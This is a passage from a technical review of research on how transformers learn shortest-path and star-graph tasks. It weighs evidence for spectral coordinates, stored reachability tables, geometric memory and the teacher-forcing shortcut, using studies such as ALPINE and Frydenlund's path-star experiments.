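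These heads match step 1 of the algorithm, but almost any path-finding method needs to look up the edges at the current node and the goal. The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is much weaker. An attention head adds up the vectors it attends to, so the output position receives a node's edges already combined. Cohen and colleagues don't identify where the model would compare the edges pair by pair. They also don't interpret several heads in the four-head and eight-head models.

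The main evidence for the coordinates is that distances between edges in the model's vectors correlate with distances in the spectral embedding. For each graph, the researchers ran 100 renumbered and reshuffled versions through the model and recorded the vector at each edge's marker after the first layer. They reduced these vectors to a few coordinates by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and averaged the distance between each pair of edges over the 100 versions. The correlation was 0.92 in the four-head model, using four principal components and four eigenvectors.

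That is a close match, but a model could produce one without computing any eigenvectors. Suppose each marker's vector recorded only the edge's two endpoints. For the path 1–2–3–4, the three vectors would be (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). Principal component analysis of these vectors gives the edges the first coordinates 1, 0 and −1, exactly as the line graph does. This is no accident. If X is the matrix with these vectors as rows, its table of similarities is

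$$XX^{\top} = A + 2I$$

where A is the line graph's connection matrix and I the identity matrix. The analysis then extracts the leading eigenvectors of this table, after subtracting the average vector. When every edge touches the same number of other edges, they are the same eigenvectors that SLN uses, and in other graphs they will often be similar.

*ICLR* (2025), a paper on how language models form representations in context, proves that if a model's vectors minimize the differences between connected nodes and don't collapse, their first two principal components are exactly the spectral embedding. A match with the spectrum may therefore reflect little more than neighbors having similar vectors. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.92 this explains. Repeating the analysis on vectors that contain only endpoints, or on an untrained network, would give a baseline.

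The first layer also seems unable to do much more than record endpoints. Every marker enters it as the same token, so a marker's attention can't depend on which edge precedes it. The marker can use position to collect the two nodes just before it, and it can pick up which nodes occur often in the prompt, but it can't yet look for other edges that contain its own two nodes. *Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (Cheng, Carin and Sra, 2024) constructs weights with which a simplified transformer computes eigenvectors of a graph's Laplacian, but the construction runs an iterative algorithm over successive layers. That transformer also receives the connections as a matrix, while the models here have to assemble them from a shuffled list.

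Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the causal mask, a marker's vector also can't reflect the whole graph unless its edge comes last. Their analysis smooths this out by averaging over 100 shuffles, but the model gets only one shuffle per prompt, so the geometry it can use is probably rougher than the correlation suggests.

The spectral account fits the eight-head model least well, even though adding heads made the models more accurate. On a second measure of agreement, cosine similarity over 10,000 examples, the models with fewer heads reached about 0.91 to 0.93, always with four eigenvectors and four principal components. The eight-head model reached only 0.83, and that took seven eigenvectors and 20 components.

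### A prediction about width

The researchers also used their account to predict which models would fail. A ten-node graph has at most 45 edges, so the Laplacian of its line graph is at most a 45×45 matrix. They reasoned that a model needs vectors with more than 45 numbers to represent this matrix fully. Models with vectors of 64 numbers or more learned the task, and a model with 32 failed. The model with 32 succeeded when the researchers limited the training graphs to 15 or 25 edges, but failed when the limit was 35.

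This is better evidence than the correlation because the test could have contradicted the theory. The second experiment is especially useful because it changes the outcome without changing the width. But the prediction doesn't follow from SLN itself, which needs one coordinate for most graphs, not 45. Any model that had to store the edge list in a single vector might need roughly one dimension per edge, whatever it did with the list afterward. Limiting the edges also shortens the prompts. The experiment tested no widths between 32 and 64, so it locates the threshold only roughly.

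None of these experiments altered the edge vectors to see whether the route changed. If the model uses spectral coordinates, replacing an edge's vector with one from another graph where the edge has nearly the same coordinates should leave the answer unchanged, and moving a wrong edge toward the goal in the embedding should make the model take it. Without such tests, Cohen and colleagues were premature in describing the learned algorithm as completely interpretable in the abstract of the workshop version.

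### Between a map and a heuristic

If the models do use SLN, whether that counts as search depends on the definition, and the field has no widely accepted one, according to the LessWrong post *searching for searching for search*. SLN isn't internal search as defined in this report, because it chooses a move with a single round of comparisons, never follows an edge beyond the current node to check where it leads, and keeps no alternatives to return to. Classical algorithms such as A* also use an estimate of the remaining distance, but unlike SLN, they can return to another branch when the estimate turns out to be wrong.

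SLN also differs from an ordinary shortcut such as the leaf rule, which depends only on whether a child has children. In SLN, a change to a distant edge can alter every coordinate and therefore the next move. The coordinates are better described as a map with approximate distances, and the choice of move as a good heuristic for reading it.

Building the map doesn't count as search even under Sheshadri and colleagues' broader definition, which requires repeated steps toward a given goal. A common way to compute eigenvectors is to repeatedly mix each node's number with its neighbors'. This does follow edges over several steps, since after n rounds each number depends on nodes up to n edges away. But the goal plays no part in it, and the coordinates are the same for every pair of start and goal. Counting this as search would also require the network to perform the rounds, and two layers leave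 little room for them.

Building the map is easier when the graph never changes, because the model can form its coordinates gradually over training instead of from scratch for each prompt, as it would have to here. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) describes similar navigation by distances between nodes in a memorized graph, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues find that a memorized graph can acquire a geometry that turns a long chain of steps into a single step.

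The models' errors give some support to the idea that they estimate distances approximately. Cohen and colleagues examined problems that a model solved less than 80 percent of the time and found that it usually gave substantial probability to paths only slightly longer than the shortest. A model that estimates distances should confuse such paths with the shortest one, while a model that searches to a fixed depth should fail mainly on distant goals. But the analysis covers only the difficult problems. In graphs this small, the best wrong path is often just one step longer, so near misses may be equally common among the problems that the models solve.

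### What might happen on larger graphs

The test graphs were new, but they don't count as unfamiliar here because they had the same range of sizes as the training graphs. Cohen and colleagues didn't test the models on larger graphs. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* reports that models in another shortest-path environment transferred well to unseen maps but consistently failed on longer problems. Those were different models, so the result is only a hint of how Cohen and colleagues' models would perform.

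Mathematical work on a related method gives another reason for caution. *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem* (Steinerberger, 2020) describes a method that computes one eigenvector for each goal, with the goal's value fixed at 0, and always moves to the neighbor with the smallest value. The method provably reaches the goal, and on trees it takes the shortest path. On other graphs, its path is usually close to the shortest. In one of the worst cases Steinerberger found, it took 22 steps when the shortest path had 17, on a graph where its paths averaged only 0.08 steps longer than the shortest.

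Yancey and Yancey (2020), in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, constructed families of graphs in which the method's paths between nearby nodes become arbitrarily long. Their result doesn't apply directly to SLN, which compares edges and uses different eigenvectors. But SLN has no comparable guarantee of reaching the goal, and it can fail to reach it on the six-node line.

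Graphs on which SLN fails would be the most useful for testing the transformers. If a model made the same mistakes as SLN, that would be strong evidence that it uses spectral distances. If it found the shortest path, it would have to be using something else, at least on those graphs. The test set contains cases that SLN could not solve with any number of coordinates, but Cohen and colleagues don't report whether the transformers failed on them too.

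## What does a model learn when the graph is stored in its weights?

A model with its graph in the weights, such as the taxi model of Manhattan, trains on some routes and must then find routes between starts and goals it has never seen paired. This may not require search. A graph of 100 nodes has at most 9,900 ordered pairs, and a large enough network could memorize a first step for each. But training covers only some pairs, so the model must infer the rest. The studies disagree about how well it does this. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that transformers fail to combine routes they learned separately, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that transformers relate nodes that never appeared together in training.

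### Two tables in one layer

In *ALPINE*, a training example for the route A→B→C is the sequence `A C A B C`, which gives the start, the goal and then the route. A node k is a valid next step if there is an edge from the current node c to k and some path leads from k to the goal g. The graph's adjacency table stores the first condition in Adj[c,k], and its reachability table stores the second in Reach[g,k]. A model that always picks a node for which both entries are 1 never makes a wrong move.

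Wang and colleagues prove that one layer with one attention head has room for both tables, provided its vectors are about as long as the number of nodes. The head attends to the goal, and its value matrix, which determines what a head passes on, holds the reachability table. The feed-forward part holds the adjacency table. In a simplified version of this model, the probability of moving to k is

$$P(k \mid c, g) = \frac{\exp\left(W^M[c,k] + W^V[g,k]\right)}{\sum_{k'} \exp\left(W^M[c,k'] + W^V[g,k']\right)}$$

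where $W^M$ is the feed-forward matrix and $W^V$ the value matrix. A node gets a high probability if both terms are high.

That such weights exist doesn't mean that training finds them. The training data supports only these two tables:

- Observed adjacency: Adj[c,k] is 1 if some training route steps from c to k.
- Observed reachability: Reach[g,k] is 1 if some training route with goal g contains k anywhere after its start.

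The second proof concerns how the weights change. The slope of the training loss with respect to an entry of $W^V$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^V[g,k]} = \sum_c N(c,g)\,P(k \mid c,g) - N(g,k)$$

Here N(c,g) counts how often the data contains a step from c with goal g, and N(g,k) counts how often k is the correct next node with goal g. The slope is the model's expected count of k minus the actual count. If k never occurs on the way to g, the actual count is zero and the slope is always positive, so every training step lowers the entry, whether or not a path leads from k to g. The same argument applies to edges and $W^M$.

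Wang and colleagues trained this simplified model on routes through a ten-node graph, using either all the one-edge routes, those plus 20 percent of the longer routes, or every possible route. The model learned the correct adjacency table from each dataset, but its reachability table contained only the relations that appeared in that dataset.

Ordinary transformers trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes behaved similarly. On the smaller graphs, almost all attention went to the goal, and a table computed from the weights closely matched the edges of the 100-node graph. When one node was reachable from another but this had not been observed, the weights were about as low as for pairs with no path. The formula also assumes that the current node and the goal contribute separately to the score. This is a good approximation for the feed-forward part, whose output had a cosine similarity of 0.87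 to 0.93 with the sum of two separate contributions.

### Two routes the model cannot join

Suppose the training data contains the routes A→B→C and C→D→E, and the model is tested on finding a route from A to E. It has seen all four edges it needs. But for goal E, the训练 data records only D and E as leading there. C doesn't count because it appeared only as the start of a route to E.

| Current node | Edge leads to | Recorded as leading to E | In both |
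|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D, E | none |
| B | C | D, E | none |
| C | D | D, E | D |
| D | E | D, E | E |

At A, node B has a high score for adjacency, and D and E have high scores for reachability. None of them has both, so the model may take the legal step to B or jump to D or E. If it chose among these three with equal probability, and again among three options at B, it would reach C one time in nine. From C, it would complete the path correctly.

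One more training route can fix this. If the data also contained a route from another start, X→B→C→D→E, the model would record B and C as leading to E. It could then go from A to E even though it had never seen them paired. So *ALPINE*'s models can solve a new pair if the first step from the start leads to a node that some training route to the same goal passed through.

Wang and colleagues sorted their test pairs by degree, the number of edges from the start to the nearest node that the data records as leading to the goal. The degree is 0 if the start itself is recorded this way. Without the route through X, the pair A–E has degree 3. In most of the models, including one with six layers and six heads, accuracy was much lower at degree 2 and above than at degrees 0 and 1.

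This result is surprising for the deeper models, because six layers should be enough to look up the nodes before E one at a time, much as the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues climbs from its goal. But adding layers improved overall accuracy only slightly, if at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards matching the frequencies in the data. If the model raised B's score for goal E, it would also give B some probability when the current node is C and the goal is E. The data never shows B as the next step in that case, so the loss would increase.

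The group also tested Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks. The 73 possible arrangements of four blocks are the graph's nodes, and the valid moves are its edges. The models reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on unseen pairs, but none of these pairs had degree 2 or more, so the result doesn't show that models can join routes on a more realistic task.

### Learning by trial and reward

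Reinforcement learning might supply the missing information, because it lets a model try routes and rewards the good ones. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, the same group (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two methods, policy gradient and Q-learning. They used a graph of 100 nodes and a one-layer model that had first trained on routes for about 20 percent of the connected pairs.

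Policy gradient makes rewarded outputs more likely. With a reward of 1 for a complete valid route and 0 otherwise, it provably has the same loss as ordinary training on the model's own correct routes. Any advantage comes from finding routes that the original data lacked. For example, if the model happened to produce X→B→C→D→E while practicing the pair X–E, that route would provide the support it needs for A–E.

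In the experiment, test accuracy rose at first under policy-gradient training, whereas further training on the original routes steadily lowered it. But the policy-gradient model produced fewer and fewer of the correct routes, until it produced only one for each training pair. Further policy-gradient training then reduced test accuracy. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited how much the model could improve.

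Q-learning trains the score of each step to equal its immediate reward plus the best score available afterward:

$$Q(g,c,k) = r(g,c,k) + \max_{k'} Q(g,k,k')$$

The second term is zero once k is the goal. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any step that isn't an edge. In the example, the step from D to E scores 1. The step from C to D then scores 0 + 1 = 1, and the same value passes back to B and A. As a result, the step from A to B scores 1, while the illegal jumps from A to D and E score 0.

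In general, they prove that the scores approach

$$\text{Adj}[c,k] + \text{Reach}[g,k] - 1$$

with the true tables, not the observed ones. This is backward chaining, but it takes place over many training updates instead of inside one pass through the network. The finished model still only has to add two stored entries.

The proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of goal, current node and next node, which removes much of what made a pair new. The experiment is more informative because its test pairs appeared in neither stage of training. Q-learning clearly beat policy gradient on test accuracy, but the results don't separate pairs by degree, so they don't show how well it handles pairs like A–E. When Q-learning was rewarded only for complete valid routes, without the check of each step, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

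### Scores that fall with distance

*Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, by Mikail Khona and seven colleagues, reaches almost the same formula as *ALPINE* but interprets it differently. Their models navigate a directed acyclic graph of 200 nodes. The training data includes every edge as a separate route and all routes between 20 percent of the connected pairs of nodes.

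To find the mechanism, the researchers reduced the model to a single attention head without a feed-forward part. The head attended mainly to the goal and the current node, so they replaced the whole model with one rule:

$$\text{next} = \arg\max_k \; e_k \cdot (v_c + v_g)$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector for node k, and $v_c$ and $v_g$ are the head's value vectors for the current node and the goal. The rule found a correct route for 99.8 percent of 500 unseen pairs, and the trained model for 99.6 percent. On a larger set, the rule and the model produced identical routes more than 75 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the model needs no information from the prompt beyond the current node and the goal.

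The product of $e_k$ and $v_c$ has the same role as $W^M[c,k]$ in *ALPINE*, and the product of $e_k$ and $v_g$ has the same role as $W^V[g,k]$. But the entries are no longer independent, because every entry that involves a node uses the same vector for it. The model solved all unseen pairs with about 20 numbers per node and did much worse with fewer. For 200 nodes, that is 4,000 numbers, a tenth of the 40,000 entries in a full reachability table. A model this small has to use the same few numbers to represent many pairs, and those numbers can also supply the entries for unseen pairs.

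Khona and colleagues found that the product of $e_k$ and $v_g$ falls as the average path from k to the goal gets longer. The model can thus move to the neighbor that scores as closest to the goal. This would explain why its routes were shorter on average than the actual routes between the same nodes, even though the training data contained all routes between the chosen pairs, not just the shortest.

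The evidence for distance is weaker than the evidence for the rule. Nodes near a goal probably appear on more of the training routes to it, so a model that stored only observed reachability might show a similar trend. The unseen pairs may also have been easy in *ALPINE*'s sense. When the training data include all routes between a fifth of the pairs, most goals will have training routes through a large share of the nodes that lead to them. An unseen start then needs only one edge to reach such a node.

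Another of their experiments does require joining routes. They arranged the 200 nodes in ten layers, with edges only from one layer to the next. They trained models on routes up to a certain length and tested them on pairs of nodes that were farther apart. No training route to the goal could have passed through any node next to the start, so every test pair has degree 2 or more. The task was to say whether a path exists. Models that wrote out a route first did better than models that answered immediately, and the advantage was greatest when the training routes were shortest.

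Khona and colleagues report that the written routes combined stretches from different training routes, which models struggle to do, according to *ALPINE*. But the score counts only the final answer, so a model could answer correctly after writing an invalid route. A breakdown of valid routes by degree would make the two studies easier to compare.

The models also learned to follow edges before they learned to reach the goal. Moves along nonexistent edges became rare early in training, while routes that ended at the wrong node started to decline only after about 200 training steps.

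A last experiment combined memory with information in the prompt. The models memorized ten separate graphs, and sample routes in each prompt showed which graphs were linked. The models could follow new sequences of linked graphs, but only if they were no longer than the longest sequence in training, which had four graphs between the first and the last.

### Fifty thousand nodes in a star

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can join many edges when no route from training helps. They used one fixed star graph, gave the model a leaf, and had it output the path from the center to that leaf. The hard part is choosing the right arm at the first step, which is where ordinary training fails when the edges are in the prompt.

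The training data contained every edge, in both directions, and complete paths for 75 percent of the arms. The test used the leaves of the other arms. Apart from the center, these arms shared no nodes with the training paths, so the model had seen their edges only one at a time. The largest graphs had 50,000 nodes and 10,000 arms, and the researchers report success on paths of 6 to 10 steps. Accuracy on unseen paths reached 100 percent, while picking an arm at random would be right once in 10,000 tries.

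The models succeeded even when the path examples trained them only on the first step. This rules out the explanation that they learned the easy steps near the leaf first and worked backward, as Maltoni and Ferrara's tree model did.

To explain the result, the researchers distinguish two ways of storing a graph. In associative memory, the vectors Φ for the nodes are arbitrary labels and a separate matrix W records which nodes are connected. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves reflect the structure of the graph. The scores that a node u gives to a node v are, in the simplest case,

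$$s_{\text{assoc}}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{geom}}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

In a star with center R and arms R→1→2→3 and R→4→5→6, a model given leaf 3 has to find the first node on the path from R. With associative memory, it must look up 2, then use 2 to look up 1. A ten-step path takes nine lookups, and learning to chain them from the final answer alone should become exponentially harder as the path gets longer. With geometric memory, nodes 1, 2 and 3 might have vectors close to (1, 0), and nodes 4, 5 and 6 vectors close to (0, 1). The model then only has to compare leaf 3 with the two nodes next to the center. Node 1 scores about 1 and node 4 about 0, however long the arms are.

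In the trained models, the vector for each leaf was closer to the vector for the first node of its own arm than to those for the first nodes of other arms. This is a correlation, but another result suggests that the arrangement matters. When the researchers froze the node vectors, leaving only associative memory, the models failed to learn the chained lookups.

### Why the cause is unclear

The geometry also appeared in models trained only on edges, without the path examples that reward a model for relating leaves to first nodes. These models could then learn the first step from path examples and reach high accuracy on unseen arms.

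A shortage of space doesn't explain the geometry either. Each vector has about 400 numbers, and theory suggests that a layer of that width can store on the order of 400², or 160,000, associations. On small graphs, models with frozen vectors learned all the edges associatively, so the geometry wasn't necessary for storing those graphs.

Models also learn associative memory more easily, taking two training steps in small test cases, compared with about 100 for geometric memory. Geometric memory isn't clearly more compact either. A star graph has about as many edges as nodes, so listing its edges takes at most about twice as much information as giving each node a suitable vector.

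Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore leave open why training moves from a solution that already fits the data to one that takes longer to reach, but they partly explain where the geometry comes from. In a much simpler network with only node vectors and no layers in between, training favors the leading eigenvectors of a matrix closely related to the graph's Laplacian. These are the same kind of coordinates that Cohen and colleagues proposed for graphs in the prompt. The leading eigenvectors also dominate when the adjacency matrix is multiplied by itself many times, which counts paths of many steps, so training on single edges can yield information about distant nodes.

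This simpler network can't store associations separately, so it doesn't show why a transformer would learn a geometric arrangement instead. Its arrangements are also tidier than a transformer's. The researchers suspect that transformers mix geometric memory with separately stored associations.

### Why one model joins edges and another does not

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that *ALPINE*'s models failed because they trained only on routes and never memorized edges as separate facts. This may be part of the reason, but *ALPINE*'s ten-node experiment suggests it is not the full explanation. All three datasets in that experiment included every edge as a one-step route, and the models still stored only observed reachability.

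The form of those examples may matter. In *ALPINE*, the edge from A to B appears as `A B A B`, a route whose goal is B, and the reverse edge never appears. The star models instead learned edges in both directions, by naming a node's neighbors with no goal given. The reverse edges were critical for the large stars but not for small graphs.

The ten-node models also couldn't form a geometry, because each node had its own fixed dimension and so no two nodes could become similar. *ALPINE*'s proof makes the same assumption, so it doesn't apply to models that learn their node vectors. But the larger models in *ALPINE* learned theirs and still did poorly at degree 2 and above, so fixed dimensions can't explain the whole difference.

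In the group's 2025 experiments, further training on the same routes lowered test accuracy, even though the late-forming geometry might suggest that more training would help.

The shape of the graph may matter most. The arms of a star meet only at the center, so knowing which arm a leaf belongs to is enough to choose the first step. In *ALPINE*'s graphs, edges connect many different parts, and closeness can be misleading. If the earlier example also had the edges A→F and E→F, with E still the goal, F would be next to E, while B would be three edges away. A model that ignored edge direction when judging closeness would go from A to F and get stuck, because no edge leads from F to E. Khona and colleagues' rule could avoid this mistake because it uses one vector for a node as a goal and another for the same node as a candidate.

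Edge direction might also explain an apparent conflict with Roy and Saparov, who stored graphs of many disconnected chains in model weights and found that larger models helped little. Removing the center of a star leaves such a graph. But their models had to determine whether a path leads from one node to another, and how close two nodes on a chain are doesn't depend on which way the edges point.

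Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their results cover mainly star graphs and one related kind of tree. To test whether *ALPINE*'s failures came from its training examples or the shape of its graphs, one could train a model on the same graphs with edges in both directions and no stated goals, then test it on pairs of degree 2 and above. The training examples would be the likely cause if the model succeeded, and the shape of the graph would be the stronger candidate if it failed.

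A model that has stored either reachability or a geometry in its weights does not need internal search when it is used, because any combining of edges already happened during training.

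## Why do models trained to predict the next token take a shortcut on star graphs?

The star graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues stored in a model's weights come from an earlier experiment in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), in which every prompt listed a new star. Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted the simplest task that still requires looking ahead. Their models failed to learn it, picking the right arm about as often as a random guess would, even though the test graphs had the same size and shape as the training graphs.

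### One choice and then a corridor

Take a star with the two arms 9→4→1→6 and 9→2→7→3. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

`7 3 | 9 4 | 2 7 | 1 6 | 9 2 | 4 1 / 9 3 =`

The answer is 9, 2, 7, 3. The model has only one choice, between 4 and 2 at the center, because every later node is the only child of the node before it. That choice is easy for a model that works backward from the goal, because 3 leads back to 7 and 7 leads back to 2.

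Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means that they predict each token of the answer while seeing the correct tokens before it. If p is the prompt together with the 9, the loss for this example is

$$-\log P(2 \mid p) \;-\; \log P(7 \mid p, 2) \;-\; \log P(3 \mid p, 2, 7)$$

The model can predict 7 without using the goal. The 2 is already in its input, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 2 and copy the other end, which an induction head can do. The same rule then gives 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat because the model relies on the correct earlier nodes, much as the horse Clever Hans relied on involuntary cues from his coach when he seemed to do arithmetic.

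They argue that the damage happens in two stages. Early in training, the model learns to follow each node to its child, and the second and third terms of the loss fall to almost nothing. After that, predicting 7 doesn't teach the model to look up the goal's parent, the first step of the climb it needs, because it can get 7 from the 2 already in view. If the 2 had been hidden, predicting 7 would have taught it that step.

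That leaves the first term, so the model has to learn the whole climb from a single node per example. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this to finding a program of l steps when each step could be any of |C| operations. One wrong operation makes the final node wrong, so partial progress earns no reward and the search has to cover about

$$|C|^{\,l}$$

programs. With ten operations and four steps, that is 10,000. They add that if training happened to favor using the same operation at every step, only |C| programs would be left to try. The calculation is an analogy more than a proof about real networks, which adjust all their weights gradually and don't test programs one at a time. A network can also fit the first node by memorizing which answer goes with which training prompt, but that is no help on a new graph.

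Unlike the leaf rule in the tree model, which makes mistakes at some forks, following the child is always correct once the model is on the right arm. Teacher forcing puts it there in every training example. The shortcut therefore makes no errors along the arm during training, and the model doesn't learn to choose the arm, which is the only real decision in the task.

### Chance accuracy on the first node

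Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 star graphs of one size, with node numbers drawn from 100 possible values. The table shows results, in percent, for GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer language model that OpenAI had pretrained on text. Path lengths include the center node.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Whole path, next-token training | Trained on the first node only | Follows any arm it is placed on | Path written backward | Teacherless training |
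|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Models trained to predict the next token picked the correct arm about as often as random guessing would. A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch did no better, and neither did Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, so the failure isn't specific to transformers.

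To check for the shortcut, the researchers placed each model on a randomly chosen arm and let it continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there. On graphs with 20 arms, the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

This also rules out the more familiar explanation that small errors add up over a long answer. A model that gets each token wrong 1 percent of the time will make at least one error in about 87 percent of 200-token answers. But given the correct first node, the small transformer completed nearly all paths, even those with 40 nodes, so almost all of its errors came at the first step.

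Writing the path backward solved the task at every size, as it did in Maltoni and Ferrara's experiment with trees. This shows that GPT-2 Large can find a node's parent in a shuffled list of edges, but not that it can do several such look-ups in a single pass.

The models trained on the first node alone did no better than chance, even though they had no later nodes to predict and so couldn't use the shortcut. The shortcut therefore interferes with learning the first node only indirectly, by removing the other training signals and leaving a problem that these models couldn't learn on its own.

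### Hiding the correct answer

Teacherless training removes the cues by replacing the correct earlier nodes in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model has to predict 2, 7 and 3 from the prompt alone. Node 3 is a copy of the goal, node 7 takes one look-up, and node 2 takes two.

Trained this way, GPT-2 Large learned four of the six graph sizes tested, including two arms of ten nodes, and scored zero on the other two. On stars with five arms, it became accurate on the first node only after the later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan infer that it worked backward from the goal and must have computed the whole path before writing anything. Working backward would produce that order of learning, but this is evidence from the network's behavior, not its internals.

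The small transformer learned only the smallest star, and Mamba learned none. So removing the shortcut worked in 5 of 18 combinations of model and size. In most of the others the models couldn't fit the training data, so something besides the shortcut must make the task difficult.

### Is the task hard in itself?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that transformer weights that solve the task exist, which rules out one possible explanation for the shortcut. The proof uses programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so any valid program proves that suitable weights exist. One program follows the arms edge by edge and requires a number of layers proportional to the path length. Another doubles its reach at each step, much as path merging does, and requires only about the logarithm of the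 length. A third, more complicated program works even under the causal mask.

The weights exist, but training has to find them. Frydenlund repeated the experiment with six-layer transformers, two million training graphs and 11 runs per setting. Each path had five nodes, and a run succeeded if it got 95 percent of paths right. With a causal mask and shuffled edges, no run succeeded for any number of arms from two to five.

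Models did much better when the edges of each arm were kept together and in order, and every run succeeded when the prompt also gave the start and goal before the graph. But this ordering allows a different shortcut, because the first node of the goal's arm is always the same number of positions before the goal. The model can find that node by counting back, without following any edges. Giving the start and goal first didn't help when the edges were shuffled again.

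A second difficulty was overfitting. With 100 node numbers, even a star with two arms of five nodes allows about 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, so a model almost never sees the same graph with two different goals. It can then learn to predict the first node from accidental correlations with any of the other nodes. Frydenlund therefore added copies of each training graph with a different goal, so that the model could learn that the answer depends specifically on the goal.

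These copies helped some models much more than others. A transformer without a causal mask, trained to fill in hidden nodes of the answer, succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of runs on graphs with two to five arms once it also had more layers. A model with no causal mask over the prompt, but which generated its answer by ordinary next-token prediction, succeeded in a few runs, at best 5 of 11. The standard design, with a causal mask throughout, still never succeeded.

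The few successes with next-token prediction, though unreliable, are important because teacher forcing gave those models the same opportunity to follow the child, and some of them still learned the first node. Frydenlund concluded that the failure comes from combining teacher forcing with a causal mask, and that shuffling the edges accounts for much of the difficulty.

### Learning the task with the shortcut still available

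A year later, Frydenlund showed that the standard design can learn the task too. The experiments used eight-layer models with a causal mask, fresh graphs throughout training, and only as many node numbers as the graph had nodes. Even with these changes, all 40 runs with ordinary training failed, including those on stars with only nine nodes. A shortage of examples can't explain the failure on these small stars, which allow at most 9! × 2 = 725,760 combinations of graph and goal. Each combination appeared more than 100 times on average in the 100 million training examples.

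Frydenlund then tried several changes separately. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, usually out of five. A dash means there was no such test.

| Change to training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 3 arms, 7 nodes | 3 arms, 9 nodes | 3 arms, 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Edges of each arm listed from the center outward, with the arms interleaved | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
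| Some correct earlier nodes hidden or replaced | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Ranking of all upcoming nodes | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mostly trees instead of stars | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Any node of the arm as the goal | 100 | 40 | 80 | – | – |
| Paths of varying length, up to the length shown | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | – |

Hiding some of the earlier nodes is a milder form of teacherless training, and its success fits the original explanation, but the success of the last two changes doesn't. When any node of the arm can be the goal, the model is still given the correct previous node when it predicts each later one, so the shortcut works just as well. Yet most runs on the smaller stars learned to predict the first node.

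These changes add easier versions of the same problem. If the goal in the example is 2, the first node is the goal itself. If the goal is 7, the model has to look up one parent, and if it is 3, the model has to look up two. A model can learn each version with the help of the one before. Varying the path length has the same effect. This also helps explain why Kim and He's models could learn the first node of stars that varied in size, whereas models trained on the first node of fixed-size stars failed.

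Training on trees works in a similar way. The researchers' training examples were 90 percent trees and 10 percent stars, and the test used only stars. Unlike a star, a tree has more forks after the first, so the model also practices on forks closer to the goal. This fits Maltoni and Ferrara's explanation of how the tree model learned to climb from the goal.

Frydenlund calls the problem supervision adulteration, meaning that extra information in the training examples spoils the signal they would otherwise provide, and concludes that breaking the task into easier parts is necessary for learning it. One result in the same paper seems to conflict with the claim that this is necessary. Every run with two to four arms of five nodes succeeded when each arm's edges were listed from the center outward, with the arms interleaved, even though this order adds no easier versions of the task and doesn't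 remove the shortcut. Easier versions may be necessary only when the edge order makes the task hard enough.

In one set of experiments, the model first had to write a list that paired the first node of every arm with the node at its end. This only requires following each arm to its end, not choosing between arms. The model learned to list the first nodes in numerical order but couldn't match them to the right ends, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund takes this to mean that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. The distinction depends partly on definitions, because reconstructing the arm to find the right first node already counts as internal search.

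Some of the original difficulty also came from incidental details of the setup. Allowing any node of the arm as the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs on stars with five-node paths. It worked in only 3 of 20 when Frydenlund went back to using a fixed training set, 100 node numbers and the question after the graph. Researchers who tried the method once or twice in that setting could easily have concluded that it doesn't work.

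### Training a model to predict more than the next node

The most successful change in the table alters what the model predicts. At each step, an additional loss asks the model to score all the remaining nodes of the path in the order in which they come:

$$\sum_{j<k} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\sigma_j - \sigma_k)\bigr)$$

Here σ_j is the score of the j-th remaining node. Before the model writes 2, it should score node 2 highest, then 7, then 3, with each score at least 1 above the next. A second part of the loss pushes all three scores above those of nodes 4, 1 and 6, which are on the wrong arm. To rank the nodes correctly, the model has to identify the whole arm before its first step. Even with this loss, no run succeeded on graphs with three arms of 15 nodes.

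Another approach is to let the model predict the answer in any order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the fact that the probability of a sequence can be split up in many ways. For the example,

$$P(2,7,3) = P(2)\,P(7 \mid 2)\,P(3 \mid 2,7) = P(3)\,P(7 \mid 3)\,P(2 \mid 3,7)$$

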